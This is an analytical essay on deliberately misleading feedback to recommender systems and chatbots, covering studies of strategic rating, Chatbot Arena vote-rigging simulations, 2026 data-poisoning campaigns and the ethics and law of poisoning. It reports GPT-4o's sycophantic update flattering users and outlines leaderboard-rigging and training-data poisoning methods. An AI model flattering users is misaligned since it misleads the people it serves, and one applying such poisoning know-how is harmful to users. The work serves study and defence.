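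People who were promised recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than people who weren't, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and clicked on the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They seem to have hurried through the music to give the algorithm more information. The promise led people who often used music services to rate 4.7 more songs, and people who rarely used them to rate 1.5 more. Frequent users probably had more to gain from good recommendations, or more practice at getting them.

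### Wanting to please the researchers

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this cannot explain all their results:

- Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it did not mention any particular button. A participant who expected recommendations had no easy way to guess that the researchers were looking for more ratings.
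- People changed behaviour that their instructions did not mention. For example, those who heard about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes.
- Age groups responded differently to the promise of recommendations. People under 35 mainly skipped more songs, while older people mainly rated more.

The first reason is the most convincing. The second is weaker, because someone who hears that listening time now matters more could infer that the researchers care less about likes. For the third, only the age difference in skipping was statistically significant, and people of different ages might also have different ideas about how to be helpful.

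Telling participants that the algorithm tracked likes affected those who expected no recommendations about as much as those who expected some. This fits the strategic explanation poorly, because if people rate songs to improve their own recommendations, the information should matter most to those who expect to receive them. Cen and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that people may bring habits from services like Spotify into the study. It may also be that many participants used whichever control the instructions drew attention to.

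More importantly for the question of misleading feedback, the experiment counted ratings without checking whether they were sincere. Someone who honestly rates 12 songs when they would normally rate six is behaving strategically but isn't misleading anyone.

### What users say they do

The evidence of false ratings comes from a survey after the listening sessions, in which Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it on real platforms. ChatGPT classified 47% of the written answers as clearly describing strategic behaviour, 28% as not describing any and 25% as unclear.

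The 47% figure is very rough. It is an average over ten ChatGPT sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so a single session could easily have produced 30% or 65%. The question also gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar ones, which may have encouraged people to say they did the same. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not represent the general population.

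The figure also covers much more than false ratings. Some people said they use private browsing or keep several accounts so that a passing interest won't affect their recommendations. One participant searches for products on Google to see ads for them. These people control which signals a company gets, but the signals may be genuine.

Others described feedback that was plainly misleading. One participant hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the study, but gave it a thumbs-up because they wanted more punk music. Another "likes" YouTube videos they dislike, "dislikes" videos they enjoy, and leaves the room while videos play, so that YouTube cannot pigeonhole them. Some people withhold "likes" from songs they enjoy, because they want to hear only those songs and not everything else by the artists.

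Much of this behaviour helps the system serve the user. Users can't say "I hate this song but I want more of this genre" with a thumbs-up button, so the punk fan had to choose between a vote that was true of the song and one that would lead to better recommendations. For a system that adapts to one person, the false vote may well be more useful. The YouTube user, by contrast, is practising obfuscation.

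A vote that helps one person can still mislead the system about others. If the service pools its users' votes, the punk fan's vote also counts as evidence that people who like punk enjoy this song, so the service may recommend it to others who hate it just as much. People with unusual tastes may have the most reason to exaggerate, since otherwise the system could treat them as typical users. Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Haupt and colleagues in which strategic users emphasize their differences from other groups, with particular effects on minorities.

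Strategic users can also make a company misread its own tests. Suppose a streaming service tries a new algorithm and users press "like" more often. Cen and colleagues point out that users might be doing this to correct suggestions they like less, in which case the company would be wrong to conclude that they prefer the new algorithm.

Chatbot users probably have less reason to behave this way. Someone who likes a song can expect similar music within minutes, but a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer may affect only a later version of the model. Cen and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results extend beyond music, though they expect strategic behaviour to be more common on services such as TikTok, where users are especially aware of the algorithm.

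### Tay

Microsoft opened Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, to Twitter users on 23 March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft said Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular users. Within hours Tay was posting racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft soon took it offline. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a company spokesperson who blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

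Tay's users were sending it messages, not rating its answers. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they wrote, and some used this function to make it post hateful statements. These posts, which included some of the worst, did not involve learning. Tay also wrote offensive replies of its own when people raised taboo subjects. It could have learned these from earlier conversations, or it could have just responded badly to the current message.

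There is good evidence that people set out to make Tay misbehave, since the posts were public and Microsoft described a coordinated effort. The evidence that they changed what Tay had learned is much weaker. A rude message to Tay or BlenderBot 3 is also not enough to show that its author was trying to change the chatbot's training.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, collects feedback that is much closer to the kind used in training. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. A false vote changes only the ranking, but developers could also train models on votes like these. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes how valuable people's preferences have been for reinforcement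 learning from human feedback. A high rank is good publicity, so developers and their fans have a reason to cheat.

The site hides the models' names so that people cannot vote for a favourite. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how well this works. The team trained simple classifiers on the words that models use, and these could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. The team then used past votes to simulate a dishonest voter who votes only when the chosen model appears:

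| Model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts the voter had to submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The Gemini model already had about 20,000 votes, so false votes made up only about 3% of its total by the time it reached first place. Submitting 45,000 prompts would be the harder part. That many are needed because the site pairs models at random, and the target model appeared in only about one pairing in 60. Limiting how many prompts each visitor can submit is therefore a useful defence.

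*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that false votes can raise a model's ranking even in pairings that don't include it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model's score depends on the scores of the models it has faced. Suppose model T has faced only model A, and each has won half the time. The formula gives them equal scores, so a false vote for A over some third model raises T's score too. A false vote about A and C helped B in the same way in the earlier reward model example.

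Min and colleagues simulated dishonest voting on a public record of about 1.7 million votes for 129 models. In the conditions most favourable to the dishonest voter, 20,000 votes raised a model by about four places on average when cast only in pairings that included the model, and by about ten when cast in any pairing. In one test, a model rose by five or six places without appearing in any of the new pairings. Adding 100,000 votes from other people reduced the gain by only about one place.

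These results are less dramatic than some summaries suggest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) says that a few hundred manipulated votes can significantly change the top rankings. Min and colleagues do write in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but the gain of ten places took 20,000 votes, and the model in most of their detailed tests started in 92nd place. Moving up the middle of a long table, where neighbouring models may have very similar scores, is different from taking first place.

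They also tested three defences:

- Suspending voters who kept giving the same response removed about 80% of the gain from one of the simpler strategies.
- Looking for voters whose records differed from normal voting caught some strategies. But when the dishonest voter cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the model lost less than 15% of its gain.
- Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results still left a gain of six or seven places at the strictest setting. This filter would also discard honest votes for a weak model that happened to give the better answer.

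Neither team cast false votes on the real site. In January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful voter's record can look normal. The site already had bot protection, voting limits and a system for detecting malicious users. It worked with the first team to add more safeguards, including logins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that the site tells developers when testing of their model begins and what alias it will have, which may make manipulation easier.

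Developers can also influence a ranking without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises private testing, which lets large companies try several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites a finding by Perlitz and colleagues that a developer can raise a model in rankings based on average win rate by adding several slightly weaker versions of it to the comparison. The original rises because it beats them all.

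### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model too flattering, is the clearest public example of ordinary users' votes being used in a major chatbot's training. OpenAI said in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it teaches its models partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and that this update had focused too much on short-term reactions. A few days later, it explained more fully how the votes had contributed.

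The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' votes, better use of the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the votes, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed to the increase in flattery.

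User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their votes, their choices between answers and how they used the chatbot. The results were good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, their votes will favour a flattering model both in training and in this kind of test, so the test does little to catch the error.

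Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the harm. Restoring the old version then took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when the metrics looked good, and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Neither statement suggests that anyone misled OpenAI, and the users who gave flattering answers a thumbs-up probably did like them. The incident does show that votes can help change a public chatbot, and that the change can get past a company's checks. A group casting false votes would have to produce enough of them itself, whereas here sincere users across the whole product were pushing in the same direction. The group also could not choose to be among the few users who tested the new model.

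### The protest campaigns of 2026

Some people openly try to damage AI systems with false information. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement whose members hope to make future models less useful by giving them misleading material to learn from. The best-known campaigns have used text on the web, which companies collect to train models and which some chatbots search when answering questions.

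Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, tries to corrupt the data used to train AI models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that it asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' web crawlers to faulty data, including computer code with logical errors. A member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. On their website, they say that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that they want to damage it.

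The project's motive is therefore unusually clear, but its effect is unknown. When Landymore wrote about it, nobody knew how many website owners would take part or whether companies could easily filter out the data. Even if the campaign works, the false data would enter through the huge amounts of text a model learns from early in training, not through anyone's ratings.

In the other campaign, members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by the summer. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one member's claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after catching it from his vice president, JD Vance. A website called WKNA49 then published the story as news.

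Later that month, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to searches, told users that Trump had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, corrected the answer and planned further changes.

The citations suggest that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist found the false article through a search and summarised it, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" the story, which sounds like training. The reports differ on the group's part in this. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the answer used Reddit as a source, whereas the AI Incident Database lists only the two news pages. Either way, the story probably originated with the group, and no rating was involved.

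Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who wrote a web page full of lies about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating them. Despite the post's title, the short delay suggests that the chatbots had looked up the page rather than been trained on it, since companies rarely retrain a large model so quickly. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which 13 words on a site such as Reddit were often enough to make AI agents produce spam.

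Web text is a more attractive target for protesters than ratings. One page can change an answer within a day, and anyone can see the result and share it. To achieve the same through ratings, a group would have to reward the false claim many times and wait for the developer to train a new version, and it might never find out whether the ratings had any effect. But false ratings could do more lasting damage, because a developer might have to retrain a model that had learned from them, whereas DuckDuckGo could correct one answer without changing the underlying model.

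Like the people who use AdNauseam to click on ads, members of r/poisonai are protesting as well as trying to confuse a machine. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. A human reader would hardly take the rabies story seriously, which may be part of the point, since the joke depends on an AI system treating it as true.

### Why the number of false ratings is unknown

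Tay, the leaderboard studies, the GPT-4o update and the protest campaigns provide no confirmed case of people changing a chatbot's training with deliberately false ratings. This absence is weak evidence that it has not happened, because false ratings are much harder for outsiders to see than false web pages, and a company that found some would have little reason to announce it.

Surveys like the one by Cen and colleagues estimate how many people ever try to influence an algorithm, which is very different from the share of ratings that are false. Suppose half of a service's users sometimes give false ratings, but only one in 50 of their ratings is false. If everyone rates equally often, 1% of all ratings are false. But a few dishonest users who rate every answer could make that share far larger, as in the earlier example where 1% of users cast about 63% of all ratings.

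Ratings rarely reveal what a person intended. The punk fan's thumbs-up looks the same in the data as one from someone who loves Blink-182. Public posts, unlike a thumbs-up, contain words that a reader can judge, but people still disagree about intent, as they did when DuckDuckGo complained of deliberate deception and Reddit saw satire.

Companies have the most evidence of false votes, because they can see when an account voted, what it voted on and how its other votes compare, but they publish little of it. OpenAI's fuller account of the GPT-4o update explains how the company uses votes but does not mention false ones or any filter for them. Chatbot Arena has been more open about its safeguards, perhaps because the credibility of its ranking depends on them. Companies may have good reason to keep the details of a filter secret, since they would help people evade it, but they could still publish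 the share of votes they discard.

Cen and colleagues call for experiments on real platforms. A company could run one without identifying individual liars. It would tell a random half of users that their ratings will help train the chatbot, promise the other half that theirs will not be used for training, and ask both halves to rate the same answers. If the two halves' average ratings differed, some people would be adjusting their feedback to influence the system. The test would miss lies that cancel each other out and raters who do not believe the promise. It could still show on which subjects people try hardest to change what a chatbot learns.

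## Attack or oversight: the ethical and legal arguments

People disagree about whether it is wrong to give a chatbot a deliberately false rating, even when they agree about the effects. Security researchers usually call it an attack. Theorists who design voting rules and auctions expect people to misreport and treat this as a flaw in the rules. Other writers defend false data as a way for people to exert pressure when they have no other say over a system that affects them.

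### Judging by the harm

On the security view, false feedback is judged by its effects. NIST, the American standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that sorts them by the stage of training, the attacker's technical goal, and what the attacker knows and can do. A fair grievance against the developer does not change the classification. This suits engineers, who must protect a system before they know who will attack it or why.

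The ethical objection to deliberately misleading feedback also concerns people who had no part in the dispute. *What is AI poisoning* (Mirjalili, 2025) describes PoisonGPT, a model that researchers deliberately corrupted to show that it could spread falsehoods while appearing completely normal. Someone with no quarrel with the developer could ask such a model about a medicine and not easily notice that the answer is false.

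But the same technique can protect people. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* announces a tool that subtly alters images to make it harder for criminals to turn them into abuse material or deepfakes with AI. The police call this data poisoning. Mirjalili notes that some artists do something similar to keep AI companies from using their work without permission.

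*POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) used poisoning to correct a system's mistakes. It simulated a bank that trains a classifier on past loans and wrongly refuses some applicants who have little money in their accounts. Volunteers with similar profiles take out loans and repay them, so the retrained classifier learns that such people repay. The simulation used 1,000 German loan applications, 800 of them for training. Ten extra loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine, or by seven when other customers' new loans also entered the data. Wrongful refusals of everyone else stayed about the same on average.

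The loans and repayments in this scheme are real, so nobody is lying. The scheme counts as poisoning only because the volunteers choose their loans for the effect on the classifier.

A defender of the security view could answer that good intentions did not prevent side effects. The bank also approved more people who would not repay, and this error rose sharply with the seventh of the ten loans. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme shifts harm to the bank and that easier credit can hurt poor borrowers in the long run. Their result supports judging poisoning by its effects rather than assuming that those effects are always bad.

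### Misreporting as normal behaviour

A citizen who votes for a second-choice candidate to keep out a worse one has misreported a preference, but hardly anyone would call this an attack on the election. Researchers in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with how rules shape what people report, view ratings the same way. If users can gain by exaggerating, the developer should change the method until they can't. The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues and the accuracy-based weights of Hao and Duan are both attempts to do this.

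Under this view, nobody needs to guess at motives. It is also fair to honest raters, who otherwise lose influence to people who know how to exaggerate. But making lies pointless can leave a group with no influence. In the earlier example of the college chatbot, the median method left out information about the Pell Grant no matter how badly the poorer 20% of users needed it. A strategyproof method ensures honest votes, but somebody still has to decide which questions go to a vote and how much each person's vote counts.

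Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. They argue that the public should have a say at every stage of development, from whether to build the system at all to the choice of data, labels, model design and training objectives. They add that some groups may deserve more weight at some stages, and that the public should set those weights democratically, for instance through a council with expert advisers. Poorer students could then have more say over which subjects a college chatbot must cover than over its tone.

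The proposal would move both the decision and the opportunity to misreport. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to a vote on training objectives with three or more options, so some voters would sometimes gain by lying there too. One advantage is that everyone could see and debate the question being voted on. Bachmann and colleagues provide a framework for comparing procedures but do not test any.

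### Data as leverage

The resistance view starts from the fact that companies depend on data from people who have little power over them. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that the public can influence companies by reducing, stopping, redirecting or manipulating the data it provides. People who stop providing data are on a data strike. Those who give it to a competitor are making a "conscious data contribution", the term used in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021). Poisoning is the form of leverage that involves manipulating the data.

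These methods suit different situations. Northwestern University's *What if we could check Big Tech* (2021) suggests that a data strike big enough to bring down a large search engine might be too hard to organise, but a smaller group could help a competitor by giving it data. Another group could poison the large search engine's data so that it fails in a way that attracts attention. The article recommends combining such pressure with regulation.

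The argument is most persuasive for people who never chose to use the system. Leonia, a small New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City, filled with traffic at rush hour because the navigation app Waze sent drivers through it to avoid the highway. Phenomenal World (2019) compares people in this position to someone who lives under a flight path but has never bought a plane ticket. Because these people are not customers, they cannot threaten to leave. Leonia closed its streets to outside drivers for a time, but the closure was illegal.

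Kulynych and colleagues call tools for such people protective optimization technologies. The people affected know the harm at first hand, and they can use the tools without the company's cooperation. For Leonia, the researchers calculated which streets to slow down with measures such as speed bumps or lower speed limits. In their model, Waze began to send drivers through the town when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could increase travel times on the chosen streets by up to 75%, Waze would not do so until highway traffic slowed to 19 miles per hour. These measures would also slow residents' journeys and probably send more traffic through some other town.

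Critics doubt that these tools will mainly help the weak. Chilson (2018), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, points to pro-government accounts that flooded Russian protesters' hashtags with nonsense and to car-sharing companies that placed fake orders with rivals. Kulynych and colleagues also expect the people with the most knowledge and resources to win an arms race. Defenders of obfuscation reply that powerful organisations need it less because they can keep secrets, censor or threaten. That explains why weak people might turn to false data, but it does not show that they will do better with it than a company. With ratings, a company that can pay for thousands of accounts has a clear advantage over a few dozen patients.

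### Dishonesty, waste, free riding and pollution

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum gave a detailed ethical defence of false data in their 2015 book *Obfuscation*. They begin with how hard it is to escape data collection. *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, an article adapted from the book, describes a woman's morning, as cameras record her in the hallway and elevator of her building, at a cash machine, outside shops and on the train, while her phone logs where she goes. She could avoid this only by giving up most of ordinary life. The book then answers four charges against obfuscation, some more convincingly than others when the false data are ratings.

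Brunton and Nissenbaum concede that obfuscation is a kind of lying, but think a lie can be justified only if it serves a legitimate end, such as resisting exploitation, and that such an end is not enough by itself. Chilson wishes they had separated false signals from true signals that mislead. This distinction is useful for ratings, because a thumbs-down on an answer the rater likes is a false statement, whereas the borrowers who repaid their loans stated nothing false. It also matters who is misled. A decoy search gives a search engine false information about one person, but a false vote in a pooled reward signal can change what a chatbot tells strangers.

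Critics of TrackMeNot, a tool that sends decoy searches, said that it wasted bandwidth and Google's server capacity. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that nobody calls a frivolous search wasteful when a person types it, so the critics are assuming that Google's wishes should outweigh the user's. Chilson answers that the owner of a resource normally decides what counts as wasting it. Howe and Nissenbaum find the charge ironic when it comes from advertisers, who use vast amounts of bandwidth themselves. A false rating uses a trivial amount of computing power, but it can waste another person's effort, because each false vote for answer B cancels an honest vote for answer A.

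Critics accuse obfuscators of free riding because they use a service that depends on other people's data. Brunton and Nissenbaum see nothing wrong with this if the obfuscation tool is freely available to everyone and leaves people who don't use it no worse off. Chilson thinks this misses the point, which is what would happen if everyone obfuscated. If everyone rated at random, developers would learn nothing from ratings, and users would lose any improvements that ratings bring. But hardly anyone rates answers, and few people would accuse those who don't of exploiting those who do.

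Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that polluting data is wrong only if the data serve an end that deserves more protection than the obfuscator's own. They contrast advertising profiles with a public health database, where false entries could deprive other people of real benefits. By this test, ratings that shape a chatbot's medical answers resemble the health database and deserve more protection than ratings that decide how many emoji it uses. Chilson adds that obfuscators can harm themselves. If a whole ethnic group falsified its census forms, policymakers might overlook its needs. A group that hides its tastes from a chatbot developer runs the same risk, much as minorities may lose when a filter discards their votes.

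Brunton and Nissenbaum leave the hard cases to politics. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just society should choose the arrangement under which the worst-off do best, and count people who know little about how companies use their data among the worst-off. Chilson objects that Rawls's theory fits many different systems of property rights, and that Brunton and Nissenbaum do not explain how society would renegotiate them. He argues that "targeted advertising is not targeted killing", so obfuscation is easier to justify against governments than against companies.

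Even sympathetic readers regard obfuscation as a stopgap. *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review of *Obfuscation* in the Yale Law Journal, calls the privacy that obfuscation offers second-best to rules and designs that make companies handle data safely.

### Poisoning as civil disobedience

The growth of anti-AI campaigns in 2026 revived the argument in a more political form. *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an article by three Monash University academics that Stuff republished from The Conversation, argues that poisoning may be justified if governments let AI companies damage people's privacy, copyright, jobs or safety. It places poisoning in a tradition that includes the bus boycott after Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat, and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes.

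The article raises a serious objection to its own case. People trust AI systems too much, so they may keep believing a model after someone has corrupted it, and the protest would then add to the harm it opposes. The article doesn't answer this objection beyond calling the question complex.

Its two comparisons also support different conclusions. The bus boycotters openly stopped riding and deceived nobody. The hotel workers who used salt deceived guests, who were not their employers. False ratings that degrade a chatbot's answers are more like the hotel workers' tactic.

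Stuff quotes Rawls's remark that civil disobedience is one of the "stabilising devices of a constitutional system". But Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public act in which people appeal to the majority's sense of justice and show respect for law in general. Someone who secretly casts false votes does neither. Poison Fountain meets only part of the definition, because its organisers announce their aim but ask website owners to hide the links. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert disobedience can also be justified. A secret saboteur might therefore be justified, but on different grounds from those Rawls gives.

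### What oversight requires

For oversight to correct a fault, someone has to find it, describe it to a person who can fix it, and be able to check the result. A false rating is a poor way to describe a fault.

Suppose patients discover that a chatbot recommends an outdated dose of a drug, and they secretly vote down every answer about their disease. The developer sees a rise in negative votes, which could mean that the answers are too long, too blunt or wrong, or that a rival company is interfering. The developer may filter the votes out. If not, the reward model learns to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes other answers from the ones that users voted down. If the alternatives are shorter but contain the same dose, training will shorten the answers without correcting the dose. Random ratings are even less informative because they favour no change at all.

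Covert resistance can still expose a problem. Kulynych and colleagues argue that when a company acts to stop a protective tool, its reaction reveals how much it depends on the power that the tool threatens. Google's removal of AdNauseam, an extension that clicks on ads automatically, arguably revealed such a dependence. Covert resistance can also carry a message to people other than its target. Howe and Nissenbaum mention ScareMail, which ended every email with an invented story full of words thought to interest American intelligence agencies. The recipients noticed the story whether or not the email provider did. Similarly, the patients could tell a newspaper what they had done, though the developer would then learn about the dose from the newspaper story rather than from the act itself.

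An open campaign can do all of this directly. The patients could publish a list of wrong answers with the correct doses, say when they will start voting, name the accounts taking part and promise to stop once the developer fixes the errors. The developer could then understand the votes, reply to them and remove them afterwards. Other users could object if they thought the patients were mistaken, which matters because nobody appointed the patients as overseers.

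An open campaign is easier to defeat, since a developer who knows which accounts are taking part can discard their votes on the first day. AdNauseam's users face the same problem. If the developer discards the votes, the campaign has to rely on publicity, and the votes mainly show how many people care. Honest votes would show that equally well. Patients who vote down only the answers with the wrong dose mislead nobody, and their votes give the developer more information.

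### Five cases

The table applies six questions to five kinds of misleading feedback.

| Case | Open? | Aim | Harm to others | In proportion? | Other channels | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings for privacy | No | Hide tastes | Slight | Doubtful, as they hide little | Not rating, opting out | Yes |
| Exaggeration by an under-served group | No | Better answers for the group | Usually slight and widely spread | Depends on the need | Often weak | Yes, by retraining |
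| Announced down-voting campaign | Yes | Correct a fault | Some good answers may suffer | Yes, if narrow and temporary | Honest reports should come first | Yes, easily |
| Planted false medical claims | No | Profit, sabotage or proving a point | Possibly severe | No | Reporting the weakness, private tests | The model yes, injuries no |
| Paid votes from false accounts | No | Usually profit | Real raters lose influence | No | Advertising, a better product | Only if the developer finds them |

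Random ratings are closer to a pointless precaution than to an attack. They favour no particular answer, and they hide little compared with what a chatbot user's prompts reveal. Not rating at all reveals even less about a user's tastes and adds no noise to other people's votes. Random ratings make more sense where a company treats a missing rating as a judgement, as Meta did with replies that got no heart.

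Exaggeration by an under-served group is ordinary strategic participation, and whether it does good depends on how strong the group's need is. In the Pell Grant example, including the information raised average welfare because the poorer 20% of users gained 10 units each, while the rest lost 1. If the poorer users gained only 2 units each, including it would lower the average by 0.4, and the break-even gain is 4. A student who gains 2 and one who gains 10 can cast the same exaggerated votes, so neither the developer nor other users can tell from the votes whether the group deserves to win. The students therefore have a better case if they also say publicly what they need and why.

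The announced campaign comes closest to oversight, but voting down every answer about a disease also suppresses good answers that a newly diagnosed patient may soon need. This is hard to defend ethically before the group has tried honest votes and a published complaint. It is easier to defend if the developer has ignored both and the errors are dangerous enough to outweigh a temporary loss of good answers.

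Planting false medical claims is an attack whatever the motive. A drug company that hides a side effect and an activist who wants to prove that chatbots are unreliable can injure the same person, and retraining the model would not undo the injury. The activist could prove the point much more safely by following the example of Hilel and colleagues, who corrupted their own copies of small open models, which the public never used, and contacted major providers about the weakness.

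Someone who buys votes from false accounts lies about how many people hold an opinion. This is wrong even in a good cause. Suppose a dozen patients pay for 61 accounts to vote down a chatbot's answers about their disease. Their complaint may be correct, but they have falsified the one fact the developer could have learned from their votes, which is how many people share it. False accounts also defeat strategyproof rules such as the median.

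### What the law says

People who give false feedback are most likely to break a company's terms of service, rather than any other rule. According to Stuff, interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms. A breach of contract is not in itself a crime, and companies usually respond by closing the account. This matters little to someone with a hundred false accounts but could seriously harm a freelancer who depends on a single real account. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026), a post in a newsletter about data leverage, describes some kinds of poisoning and obfuscation as "absolutely lawful" even though they may violate terms of service.

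Criminal law is less certain. Stuff says that British or American computer-misuse laws may apply to individuals who poison data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts by people who intend to impair a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about doing so. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to knowingly send information or commands and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation, and defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data.

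A false vote could arguably impair data in both senses. The vote is less clearly unauthorised, because the developer supplied the button and invited the user to press it. A person who opens new accounts after a ban, or writes a program to get around voting limits, would find it harder to claim permission.

Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement to gain money or property, or to make someone else lose it or risk losing it. The statement can be made to a machine. A company that buys votes to promote its product fits this description far better than a user who hides their tastes.

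Howe and Nissenbaum also answer the charge that AdNauseam commits click fraud. They reply that click fraud means clicking on ads for financial gain, which AdNauseam's users don't seek, and that an automatic click is legitimate if the user chose to have the program act for them. This distinction is morally reasonable, but it is not a complete legal defence in England, where an intention to cause loss can be enough. The 2021 experiment showed that advertisers may have to pay for decoy clicks, though a prosecutor would still have to prove both dishonesty and an intention to cause loss.

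The European Union's AI Act puts the burden on developers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, with measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, but a general chatbot or a music recommender is usually not high-risk. Article 15 does not make a user's false rating illegal. It could require a bank to guard against schemes like the one Kulynych and colleagues simulated, although customers with real loans may not count as unauthorised third parties.

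The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Channels that could replace covert resistance

Howe and Nissenbaum, following Nissenbaum's book with Brunton, ask whether the makers of an obfuscation tool have a laudable aim and whether they could achieve it another way with fewer drawbacks. The answer to the second question has changed for chatbots. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* argues that people can leave a chatbot more easily than many older digital services, because their data are mostly text and easy to export. It recommends that users opt out of having their conversations used for training, switch regularly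 between products, and keep copies of their most useful chats. It sets poisoning aside as ethically and legally complicated and focuses on methods that are "lawful and legible".

Legible methods can also attract far more people. The guide reports that QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI in early 2026, claimed 1.5 million participants, though it treats this figure as a noisy signal. The Reddit group r/poisonai had about 45,000 members that summer. A boycott deprives a company of customers as well as data without requiring anyone to lie.

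Leaving is harder to recommend to people who want a system to serve them better. Opting out protects a person's privacy, but it also removes their preferences from training. If the poorer students opt out, the college chatbot will learn even more from everyone else. According to the guide, a small group can still have leverage if it holds knowledge that the developer needs. General training data now come from so many people that one person's share hardly matters. But a specialised subject may have only ten experts, and they can refuse to supply data or evaluate the model until the developer listens. Patients with a rare disease and their doctors might have this kind of leverage.

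Neither option helps people like the residents of Leonia, who have no account to close. They need a right to challenge the system even if they don't use it. European data protection law gives people some rights to contest fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. These rights help one applicant at a time and do not cover a chatbot's bad advice or the traffic a navigation app sends through a town.

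Developers could make much covert resistance unnecessary by letting people say what they mean. The punk fan in the music experiment would not have needed a false vote if the player had offered a button for "more of this genre". A chatbot could let users report an error separately from their opinion of the answer, show how many others had reported it, and publish the developer's reply. People would still have reasons to exaggerate, but the developer would know which error or preference they were exaggerating.

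Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or regulators with technical expertise could represent people who cannot judge the technical choices. If a patients' charity had the right to test a chatbot before each release and to get a public answer about any error it found, it could speak for patients whether or not they use the chatbot. Unlike an anonymous rater, it would also risk its reputation by making false complaints.
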